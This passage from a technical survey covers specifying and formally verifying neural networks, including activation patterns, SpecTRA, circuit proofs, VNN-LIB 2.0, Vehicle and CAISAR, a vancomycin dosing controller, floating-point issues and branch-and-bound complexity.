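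They also combined patterns with balls. For seven MNIST images with known counterexamples nearby, they used Marabou to check only those inputs in the ball that also follow the pattern for δ = 0.99. It proved all seven robust at a radius of 0.05 and six of them at 0.3. The known counterexamples still fool the network, but the proof excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. The result therefore protects a system only if it checks every input against the pattern and rejects those that don't match, which would mean rejecting about 15% of genuine 1s.

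### Removing unnecessary neurons

The 2024 work removes conditions that the proof doesn't need in order to recover the lost images. Its basic algorithm starts from a proved pattern, removes the condition on one neuron and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the condition. Once it has tried every neuron, the pattern is minimal, meaning that freeing any more neurons would break the proof. There may be several minimal patterns of different sizes.

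| Digit | Neurons before | Neurons after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

This takes more than 700 calls to the verifier per digit. A faster version frees random groups of neurons and needs about 30 calls, but covers roughly 5 percentage points fewer images. The patterns in the table may not be quite minimal, because the algorithm keeps any neuron for which the verifier runs out of time.

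Geng and colleagues also estimate that the region for the digit 0 grew by a factor of 10⁸. In a space of 784 dimensions, making each side of a box 2.4% longer is enough to increase its volume that much, so the coverage of test images is a more informative measure.

Verification is not yet possible for VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, so Geng and colleagues instead estimated patterns from adversarial inputs. These patterns rejected every adversarial image in their test. The images came from the same two attacks they had used to choose the neurons, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner. Neither attack tried to match the pattern while also fooling the network, so the result is weak evidence of a defence.

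### Properties of readable inputs

Activation patterns are hard to interpret because they refer to hidden neurons. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) had earlier shown how to turn some of them into conditions on the input. If a pattern fixes a neuron and all the neurons that feed into it, every condition becomes a linear inequality on the inputs, so the region is convex. They call this an input property. A layer property fixes neurons in a single hidden layer. It corresponds to a union of many convex regions, so it usually covers more inputs.

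To find an input property, their algorithm starts with one input and records whether each neuron is active. The network is linear over all inputs that share this activation pattern, so requiring the desired class to score highest is a linear condition. The algorithm then drops the constraints on whole layers, starting from the last, and then on single neurons, as long as the verifier Reluplex can still prove that the remaining constraints guarantee the desired class.

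This repairs the failed pattern on the example network. Starting from (0.4, 0.8), with h1 on and h2 off, the condition that A wins is x1 + x2 > 0.75. The input property is therefore

if x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 0.75, then the network predicts A.

It covers about 36% of the unit square. The largest ball around (0.4, 0.8) on which the network always predicts A has a radius just under 0.225 and covers about 19%.

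For layer properties, Gopinath and colleagues use a method that takes less computation. They record which neurons are on for many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the output from these states. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern for a verifier to check. On one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, they found a pattern in the fifth hidden layer for the advisory "clear of conflict". It matched 109,417 of their 384,221 labelled inputs, and after two rounds of strengthening, Reluplex proved the resulting property within five minutes. They also proved 3,600 input properties derived from it, each in about a minute.

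Because the ACAS Xu inputs are physical quantities, these properties could be converted into ranges. Under one of them, the network should advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, its direction is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, its relative heading is −2.83 radians, its speed is 300 feet per second and the ownship's speed is 414.3 to 506.86 feet per second. Like some of the hand-written properties, this one is very narrow, since two of the five inputs have a single permitted value. In another published example, the direction ranges from −0.314 to −3.14. The lower limit is above the upper limit, so the property as printed applies to no input, and a verifier would accept it as true. The two numbers were probably swapped by mistake.

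### Specifications from older programs

Neural networks in computer systems often replace programs that engineers have used for years. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses these older programs as references for specifying the networks. Its tool, SpecTRA, needs only records of what the programs did, so it works even without their source code.

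The main test case is Pensieve, a network that chooses one of six bit rates for the next four-second piece of a streamed video. A high bit rate gives a better picture, but the video stops if the buffer runs out. The two references are a rule based on the buffer and a method that predicts future conditions. SpecTRA proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the input space into equal cells and keeps those with enough records from both references.
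2. For each cell, it collects every bit rate that either reference chose there. If that includes all six, the cell gives no guidance, and SpecTRA drops it.
3. It groups nearby cells with similar outputs.
4. It draws the smallest box around each group. The box becomes the precondition, and the bit rates chosen inside it become the postcondition.

This produced 30 properties in less than 30 seconds. One applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three pieces each took between 2.8 seconds and a set maximum to download. It permits only the two lowest bit rates, 300 and 750 kilobits per second, which makes sense when the video is about to run out.

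Chaudhary and colleagues then checked three sizes of Pensieve with a verifier:

| Network | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Yet on recorded test runs, the same networks complied in 97% to 99% of the cases that the properties covered. Some violations may never occur in practice, because the properties restrict only the buffer and the download times. The verifier could combine these with any values in the recorded ranges of the other inputs, including combinations that no real connection would produce. Other violations look like real faults. With a single piece of video in the buffer and a slow recent download, the large network chose the highest bit rate, where the buffer rule would have chosen the lowest.

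SpecTRA gave a much weaker result for Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data. Its only property for Aurora requires the sending rate to go up or down, which rules out only a change of exactly zero. Since Aurora's output is a real number, almost any network would satisfy this on nearly every input. The verifier still ran out of time on all three versions.

### Whether a derived specification repeats mistakes

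A specification taken from a network can turn the network's mistakes into requirements. Suppose the correct class in the unit square is A exactly when x2 is at least 0.5. At (0.4, 0.45), the example network gives A a score of 1.7 and B a score of 1.5, so it wrongly chooses A. The point meets both conditions of the inferred input property, so the property requires this wrong answer. A retrained network that corrected the mistake would violate the property.

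Using data as the specification mostly avoids this problem, because people supply the labels. Activation patterns avoid it only in part. The labels determine which neurons go into the pattern, but the network's weights determine which inputs follow it. A proof shows that the network assigns all those inputs to class 1, not that they are 1s. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows a proved pattern for 1. They attribute the mismatch to the label, since such images are ambiguous to people too. They may well be right, but the method provides no way to distinguish a wrong label from a wrong network.

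Test labels suggest that such conflicts are rare for ordinary images. Across the ten patterns for δ = 0.99, 7,815 test images followed the pattern of their own digit and 24 followed the pattern of another. But the regions also contain inputs unlike anything in the test set, and nobody has checked the answers for those.

Gopinath and colleagues showed their inferred ranges to domain experts, who confirmed, for example, that for one combination of distance, direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft don't affect the advice "clear of conflict". This answers the circularity objection well, because the experts' approval comes from outside the network. But it works only when people can read the properties, and nobody could review hundreds of inequalities on pixels.

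The objection also doesn't apply when the inferred pattern is only a step in proving a property that experts wrote. The pattern doesn't need to describe desirable behaviour, because it isn't part of the final result. To prove that A implies B, a verifier can prove that A implies a layer pattern and that the pattern implies B. Using one such pattern cut the time for a proof about ACAS Xu from 31 minutes to 7.

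SpecTRA uses no information from the network under test, so its properties can't encode that network's mistakes, but they can encode mistakes in the older programs used as references. Using two references reduces the risk that a quirk of one becomes a requirement. The boxes also introduce errors, because they can include situations that neither reference handled. On the test records, the predictive reference violated the properties in 13% of the cases they covered. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe the properties as guidance rather than strict requirements, since a network that improves on its predecessors must sometimes behave differently from them.

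Specifications from references also remain usable after retraining. An activation pattern applies to only one set of weights, because neuron 12 may have a different role in the next version. Engineers can't use the old pattern to tell whether the new network has improved, but they can check both versions against the same 30 properties.

### Proved properties of circuits

One kind of specification is supposed to copy the network, mistakes included. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small subnetwork that they claim is responsible for it. To test the claim, they keep the circuit, replace the outputs of all other components with fixed values, and see whether the result stays the same. Most do this on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* turns the claim into a property of a whole region Z:

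for every z in Z: ‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_C is the network with everything outside circuit C fixed, and δ is now the permitted difference in the outputs. A verifier can check this using the two-copy construction for pairs of runs, with the circuit as one of the copies.

Suppose someone claims that h1 alone explains the example network's scores near (1, 0.5). The circuit for this claim fixes h2 at 0.5, its value at that point, so it matches the network exactly there. But within an L-infinity distance of 0.2, the network's h2 ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, so the circuit's score B can be wrong by up to 0.4. The claim therefore holds for δ = 0.4 but not for δ = 0.3.

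The experiments compare two searches that remove components one at a time. The first removes a component if the circuit still matches on sampled inputs, and the second only if a verifier proves that it matches across the whole region. The components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three datasets, which include TaxiNet, a set of images for guiding an aircraft along a taxiway.

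| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

All the proved circuits hold, because the search accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than those from the sampled search, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second.

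The fixed values for the other components are also questionable. Zero is a common choice, but a component may never output it in normal use. A second property therefore requires the circuit to match for every combination of values that the other components can take as the input varies over a region. When researchers found circuits by fixing these components at zero or at their average values, between 33% and 63% of the circuits satisfied this property, depending on the dataset and the value used.

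People usually want the smallest circuit that works, and "smallest" also needs a definition. In an example from the same work, a network has six components, which compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0. Each input is 0 or 1, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and the result is always x2. A search that removes one component at a time can drop only the sixth, because removing any one of the other five changes the result. The remaining circuit makes x1 seem to matter, although the first component is enough on its own. The search can't get stuck this way if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The paper proves that this condition holds when a circuit must satisfy both properties, provided that the second covers at least the same inputs as the first and allows the components' values to vary independently. Even then,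 the search guarantees only a circuit from which nothing more can be removed, and a different circuit may be smaller. In the example, the second and fourth components together compute x2 and neither is enough alone, but the first component computes x2 by itself.

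## Languages for writing specifications

The earlier sections state properties as formulas for people to read. Before a program can check a property, someone has to write it in a language with fixed rules. The common format for verifiers is VNN-LIB, which is related to the language used by general-purpose logic solvers. A VNN-LIB file contains only the property. The network is stored in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange), which most machine-learning frameworks can export.

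### Asking for a violation

A VNN-LIB query describes a violation, so whoever writes it has to negate the postcondition by hand. Take the example network again, with score A = 2·relu(x1 + x2) and score B = relu(x1 − x2) + 1.5 on the unit square. This query asks whether the network is robust at (1, 0.5) for an L-infinity distance of 0.2:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.8))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 0.3))
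(assert (<= X1 0.7))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

VNN-LIB counts from zero, so X0 and X1 are the inputs x1 and x2, and Y0 and Y1 are scores A and B. The operator comes first, so the last line means that score A is at most score B. The verifier looks for an input that makes all five lines true. None exists, because the margin of A is at least 0.2 throughout the region, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds.

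For a distance of 0.3, only the limits on the inputs change:

```
(assert (>= X0 0.7))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 0.2))
(assert (<= X1 0.8))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

This query is satisfiable. The verifier might return (0.7, 0.2), where score A is 1.8 and score B is 2.0, so the property is false.

A small mistake in the last line can change what the verifier checks. If someone forgot the negation and wrote `(> Y0 Y1)`, the first query would be satisfiable too, and the verifier might return (1, 0.5), an input on which the network behaves correctly. The choice between `<=` and `<` determines whether a tie counts as a violation. At a distance of exactly 0.25, the two classes tie at (0.75, 0.25), so the query is satisfiable with `<=` and unsatisfiable with `<`.

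### Version 1.0 and its faults

Many verifiers accept VNN-LIB 1.0, and the annual verification competition adopted it. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four serious faults in it:

- It has no formal grammar, so developers of different verifiers have implemented incompatible variants.
- It allows only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users have to merge two copies into one ONNX file (the self-composition described earlier). The verifier then can't reuse what it has worked out about one copy for the other, and the merged file is not the one that the product will run.
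- It has no numeric types, so a query can't specify whether the arithmetic is exact or rounded.
- It has no formal semantics, meaning no precise rule that turns a query into a mathematical question. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier answers queries correctly.

### What version 2.0 adds

Queries in version 2.0 follow a formal grammar and declare each network before making assertions about it. The following query checks monotonicity by using two copies of the example network to test whether raising x1 can ever lower the margin of class A on the unit square. The first line, which gives the version number, is omitted.

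```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> (- Y[0] Y[1]) (- V[0] V[1])))
```

The second run has the same x2 as the first and an x1 at least as large. The last line describes a violation, in which the first run has the larger margin. The query is unsatisfiable, so the margin is monotone in x1. If we let both inputs go down to −1 by changing each `0.0` to `-1.0`, the query becomes satisfiable. One solution is X = (0, −1) and U = (0.5, −1), where the margins are −2.5 and −3.

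The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same network, so a verifier can transfer bounds from one copy to the other. The `isomorphic-to` declaration is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Queries can also refer to values inside a network. For example, the previous section considered the activation pattern "h1 on and h2 off" as a candidate condition for class A. If H stands for the two hidden outputs, a query can assert that H[0] is positive, H[1] is zero and score A is at most score B. The verifier would find a counterexample such as (0.2, 0.3). A hidden variable has to refer to a value by its name in the ONNX file, so re-exporting the network with different names may break the query. Input and output declarations avoid this problem because they match the file by position.

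Each variable has a numeric type, such as `float32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. The new type `real` allows a verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed program will round. Most established verifiers already do this. The type makes the assumption explicit, but it doesn't make their results valid for the rounded program.

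Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its definitions fit together. This is useful because a written standard can contradict itself. In the printed paper's example of two copies, for instance, the second network is named `f-copy`, but the printed grammar doesn't allow hyphens in names.

The semantics of VNN-LIB is still incomplete because ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of a "network theory", a list of everything that a model format must supply, including its numeric types and the function that each model computes. When ONNX changes, only the network theory has to change. But until someone writes that theory for ONNX, a query about an ONNX file has no fully precise meaning. A working group formed in 2024 is developing a semantics for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release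 date.

Version 2.0 is still laborious to write by hand. Its assertions refer to single numbers, so setting a lower and an upper bound on every pixel of a 784-pixel image takes 1,568 comparisons. The writer also still has to negate the postcondition.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Higher-level languages generate these long queries from short specifications. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which the one-line formula for robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. In Vehicle, a language designed for neural network properties, the first query of this section could look like this:

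```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall x .
  0.8 <= x ! 0 <= 1 and 0.3 <= x ! 1 <= 0.7 =>
  f x ! 0 > f x ! 1
```

Here `x ! 0` is the first element of x. The specification describes the desired behaviour, and the compiler produces the negated query. The length of each vector is part of its type, so the compiler can reject a reference to a third input before verification starts.

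Vehicle compiles a single specification into queries for a verifier, a loss for training and definitions for a proof assistant. This is useful because people who write the training loss and the verification query separately can easily encode two different properties, as Casadio and colleagues found for robustness.

CAISAR, the platform by Alberti and colleagues, translates a specification for nine verification tools. Its language extends WhyML, which programmers already use to verify ordinary software. One example requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every input whose five elements lie between 0 and 1. Most verifiers accept only one network, so CAISAR can move parts of a specification, such as the subtraction of the two outputs, into a larger network that contains both. It can also convert support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into the same internal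 form.

Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and can't combine several of them on one problem. CAISAR doesn't generate a training loss, and its types can't include the length of a vector, so users have to state lengths as separate conditions. CAISAR therefore seems the better choice for comparing verifiers, and Vehicle for connecting a network to its training or to a proof about the surrounding system.

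### A drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle to link a network property to a proof about repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and may not cure the infection if it is too low. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and was trained on simulated patients dosed by a rule-based controller.

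The requirement on the whole system is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however long the treatment lasts. A network verifier can't check this directly because it involves exponential functions and unlimited time. In the model, a dose D adds this much to the concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑ·t) − e^(−kₐ·t))

The constants kₐ and kₑ describe how quickly the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume it spreads through. The added concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as K·D, where K is a constant for each patient. This leads to a much simpler property of the network f, with the other four inputs left out of the notation:

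for every c from 0 to C_safe: c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe

The current concentration c plus the peak of the new dose must stay within the limit. This condition is linear in c and the dose, so a verifier for ReLU networks can check it.

With invented values of kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the concentration peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each milligram adds about 0.0155 mg per litre at the peak. If the limit is 40 mg per litre and the current concentration is 30, the network may give at most 646 mg.

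Sirman and colleagues then proved in Rocq, another proof assistant, that this condition guarantees the requirement for any number of doses. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, the contributions of all earlier doses have passed their peaks when the patient receives a new one. The total therefore never rises above c plus the new peak, which is within the limit. The next dose again starts from a safe concentration, so the argument repeats. Because the Rocq proof covers any values of the constants, a new patient requires another run of the verifier but no new proof.

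The verifier needed two approximations. In the first, Vehicle replaces the exponentials, whose values are generally irrational, with upper and lower bounds that Rocq has to confirm. With the numbers above, the two exponentials are about 0.7743 and 0.0774. Replacing them with 0.775 and 0.077 slightly overestimates the peak and lowers the largest permitted dose from 646 to 645 mg.

Rounding in the other direction would permit a slightly too large dose. The direction for each exponential depends on whether kₐ or kₑ is larger. The paper's explanation swaps the two cases, so anyone who followed it would underestimate the peak, but the published code handles both cases correctly.

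The second approximation is due to the verifier, Marabou, which can't handle strict inequalities in a query. Negating "≤" gives ">", so Sirman and colleagues made their requirements strict, including one that the dose must be positive. But when the concentration is exactly at the limit, no positive dose is safe. They therefore applied the main condition only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, the dose must be smaller than a small number ε, and any dose below ε counts as zero. Whoever builds the real system has to make sure it treats such doses as zero.

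The specification protects patients only from overdoses. A network that always proposed a dose just below ε would satisfy it without treating anyone. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they wanted to demonstrate the method. The proof also depends on a model that assumes patients swallow the drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The verified input range stops at a body temperature of 40 °C, so the guarantee doesn't cover patients with higher fevers.

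The main theorem also has a gap at the start of treatment. As printed, its total concentration adds up only the doses the controller has given and leaves out any drug already in the blood, although the theorem allows patients to start with some. The same argument should work if the total included an initial amount that is already falling.

Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an axiom without checking it, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the whole proof. One remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a simpler program can check. Marabou can produce these certificates. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, while a separate checker that uses exact arithmetic is slower.

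### Turning a formula into a loss

A differentiable logic replaces a true-or-false formula with a number that training can reduce gradually. One of the best known is DL2. In the presentation by Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, its main rules are as follows:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| P and Q | loss of P + loss of Q |
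| P or Q | loss of P × loss of Q |

With these rules, the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true. At (0.7, 0.2), the example network gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 2.0. The condition "B ≤ A" has a loss of 0.2, and "B ≤ 1.9" has a loss of 0.1. Joining them with "and" gives a loss of 0.3, while "or" gives 0.02. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For example, increasing the factor 2 in score A to 2.3 raises that score to 2.07, which reduces the first loss to zero.

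Gödel logic gives each formula a truth value between 0 and 1 and takes the minimum for "and". If two conditions have truth values of 0.3 and 0.6, their conjunction has a value of 0.3, and raising the 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change it. Researchers would prefer any improvement in either condition to raise the value of the conjunction, a property they call shadow-lifting.

DL2 adds the losses of conditions joined by "and", so improving any one of them lowers the total, but "P and P" gets twice the loss of "P", although the two formulas mean the same. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can have all three desirable properties: shadow-lifting (improving any one condition improves the result), the same value for "P and P" as for "P", and a result that doesn't depend on how a longer list of conditions is grouped. Affeldt and colleagues also compared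 several logics in the Rocq proof assistant and found errors in earlier publications.

Reaching zero loss doesn't prove a property that begins with "for all x", because training evaluates the loss only on finitely many inputs. The example network predicts B on about 3.7% of the allowed region within a distance of 0.3 of (1, 0.5). Fifty random samples have about a 15% chance of all missing that part, in which case the average loss for "B ≤ A" is exactly zero although the property is false. Searching for high-loss inputs with PGD makes a miss less likely but can't rule it out. Cordeiro and colleagues call this translation into a loss the weakest form of property-based training. Certified training gives stronger guarantees but supports fewer kinds of property. Training with a loss can make a network easier to verify, as it did in some experiments by Casadio and colleagues, but a verifier still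 has to check the result.

### From the network's numbers to the problem's units

Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a whole program into three steps:

1. The network has a property stated in its own rescaled numbers.
2. The network together with its conversions therefore has a property stated in the units of the problem.
3. The program that contains them therefore meets its requirement.

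A network verifier establishes only the first. In the vancomycin case, the Vehicle specification handles the second by including the conversion, which subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation, using values from a file. The Rocq proof provides the third.

A specification can include the conversion between physical measurements and rescaled inputs and still confuse the two. The published vancomycin specification gives each its own type, but both types are names for a list of five real numbers. It declares that the function for checking physical ranges, such as a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, takes *rescaled* inputs, and Vehicle can't detect the mistake because the types are identical. The mistake is harmless here because the specification applies the function to physical measurements. If the types were distinct to the compiler, it could catch the same mistake where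 it does matter.

An exact specification of a yes-or-no input, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", needs the condition "x = 0 or x = 1", but each additional "or" makes verification take much more computation. People often write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof for the whole interval also holds for 0 and 1, but a counterexample at x = 0.97 may be meaningless because the real input never takes that value.

### The exported model file

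Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to ONNX for the verifier, and may run another version in the product. The verifier's proof applies to the exported file. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified, and there is no standard way to translate the file back to the original. ONNX also describes some operations loosely. Its documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, defines the computation in one vague sentence.

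Even when the file is correct, the software that runs it can merge layers for speed or choose a different algorithm for the same convolution. These versions are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give slightly different results on a computer. Differences outside the network can be larger. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6% difference in accuracy across whole image-recognition systems, including their cameras and image processing.

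### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Computers usually store a network's values as 32-bit floating-point numbers and round after each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result, because (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). An ONNX file doesn't fully specify that order.

Whether rounding matters depends on how close the property is to failing. For the example network and a distance of 0.2, the lowest margin is 0.2, far larger than any rounding error in such a small network. For a distance of 0.24999999, the property still holds in real arithmetic, but the lowest margin is only 0.00000004. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2 are about 0.0000002 apart, so the computed scores could tie. A postcondition that requires a minimum margin would allow for rounding errors up to a known size, but bounding those errors is harder in a deep network.

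Attackers can exploit the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found floating-point inputs that violated properties verifiers had proved for real numbers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. A verifier can also make the opposite error and find a counterexample in real numbers that is not a counterexample for the program.

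One approach is to verify the program code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. One of the functions is SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for about 15.000003, so the code violates monotonicity.

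Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The researchers knew the expected answers in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no definite answer for the rest. More than a fifth of the definite answers were wrong. The table shows the three tools with the most correct answers.

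| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |

Most of the 225 wrong answers were false alarms. Only 10 were cases where a tool, PeSCo each time, declared a faulty program safe, but this is the more dangerous kind of error. Manino and colleagues all work on ESBMC, which had the best record among the tools that gave no wrong answers, though they ran it unchanged, with its competition settings.

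Size was a major obstacle. The average verifier correctly solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. Many verifiers also had trouble with mathematical functions such as the exponential, because they don't have a definition of them. On the 180 programs that call such functions, adding an implementation from the MUSL library removed almost all of the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka. It had little effect on the other programs, where CBMC's wrong answers remained. With the same library, two other tools gave more definite answers on the 180 programs, but most of those answers were wrong.

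These results are for the 2024 versions of the tools, and ESBMC has not improved steadily since. The 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but got 10 wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. Floating-point code verifiers are therefore not yet a practical replacement for real-number verifiers, except perhaps for very small networks.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by converting a network to integers, often 8-bit ones. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow. However, the converted network is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically carry over, and mainstream real-number verifiers can't represent the converted network directly.

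## What it costs to check each kind of property

Verifiers that ignore rounding have an easier task, but they still often run out of time. An incomplete verifier approximates the calculation and may stop without an answer. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, though some problems could take centuries.

### Bounding and splitting

The example network has scores A = 2·relu(x1 + x2) and B = relu(x1 − x2) + 1.5 on the unit square. To prove the property "if x2 is at most 0.1, class B wins", a verifier has to show that A − B is negative throughout that part of the square.

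Interval arithmetic is the cheapest method. It carries a lower and an upper limit through each step:

- x1 + x2 is between 0 and 1.1, so score A is between 0 and 2.2.
- x1 − x2 is between −0.1 and 1, so score B is between 1.5 and 2.5.
- Score A minus score B is therefore at most 2.2 − 1.5 = +0.7.

This leaves the property undecided. The bound combines the highest A, which occurs at (1, 0.1), with the lowest B, which requires x1 ≤ x2. No single input gives both values. At (1, 0.1) the true difference is −0.2, so the suspected violation is a false alarm. Such errors grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, using intervals for some intermediate steps shifted the output bounds by up to 5.6 for a four-layer digit classifier and by up to 792 for a six-layer one.

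A complete verifier can split the problem on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The difference is x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5, which is at most −0.2.
- If x1 < x2, the second ReLU outputs 0 and both inputs are at most 0.1. The difference is 2·(x1 + x2) − 1.5, which is at most −1.1.

Both bounds are negative, so the property holds. This is a small example of branch and bound, which computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats for each part. Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer, so the process must end.

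Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. CROWN, the method behind several leading verifiers, replaces an undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. The lower line can be λz for any λ between 0 and 1, because relu(z) is never less than λz. For this property, the resulting bound is 0.7 − 0.9λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the interval bound, while λ = 1 gives −0.2, which proves the property without splitting. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best λ for each neuron.

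That doesn't always work. We proved in the first section that A wins whenever x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at least 0.25. If we lower the second limit to 0.24, the property is still true, with a lowest margin of 0.02. But this proof needs the line above the ReLU, which has no adjustable slope, and the bound comes out at about −0.02, so proving the property requires a split.

Larger problems produce a tree of subproblems. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that violates its specification. The first bound is −2.1, where a positive number would mean a proof, and the suspected counterexample is a false alarm. Splitting the problem gives two subproblems with bounds of −2 and −1.8, whose suspected counterexamples are also false alarms. Of the four subproblems at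 the next level, two are proved, one gives another false alarm and one contains a real counterexample. The paper's tool finds this counterexample two steps sooner by first exploring the subproblem it judges most likely to contain one. This ordering made verification up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, but it helps mainly when the property is false, since a proof has to cover every branch.

When a property is true, a verifier can save time by skipping levels of the tree of subproblems. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, split on several ReLUs at once and then search each path for the point where the proof first succeeds. This cut average verification time by 17% to 30%. The tree sizes they report for five image classifiers range from 163 to 2,535 subproblems.

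### Why exact checking is NP-complete

Those trees are tiny compared with the worst case. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of signs. Katz and colleagues proved in the *Reluplex* paper that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some networks.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a short piece of evidence for "yes". Here the evidence is a list of which ReLUs are on and which output condition fails. Solving a linear program then shows whether any input fits both. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

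To show that the search is that hard, one translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses that each join three conditions with "or", such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c),

and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The version of the construction in Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, works as follows:

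1. Each variable becomes an input z. The network computes 2(z − ½) for "a" and 2(½ − z) for "not a", and cuts both off at 0 and 1. At most one of them can be positive.
2. For each clause, the network adds up its three values and cuts the sum off at 1.
3. The output is the sum over all clauses.

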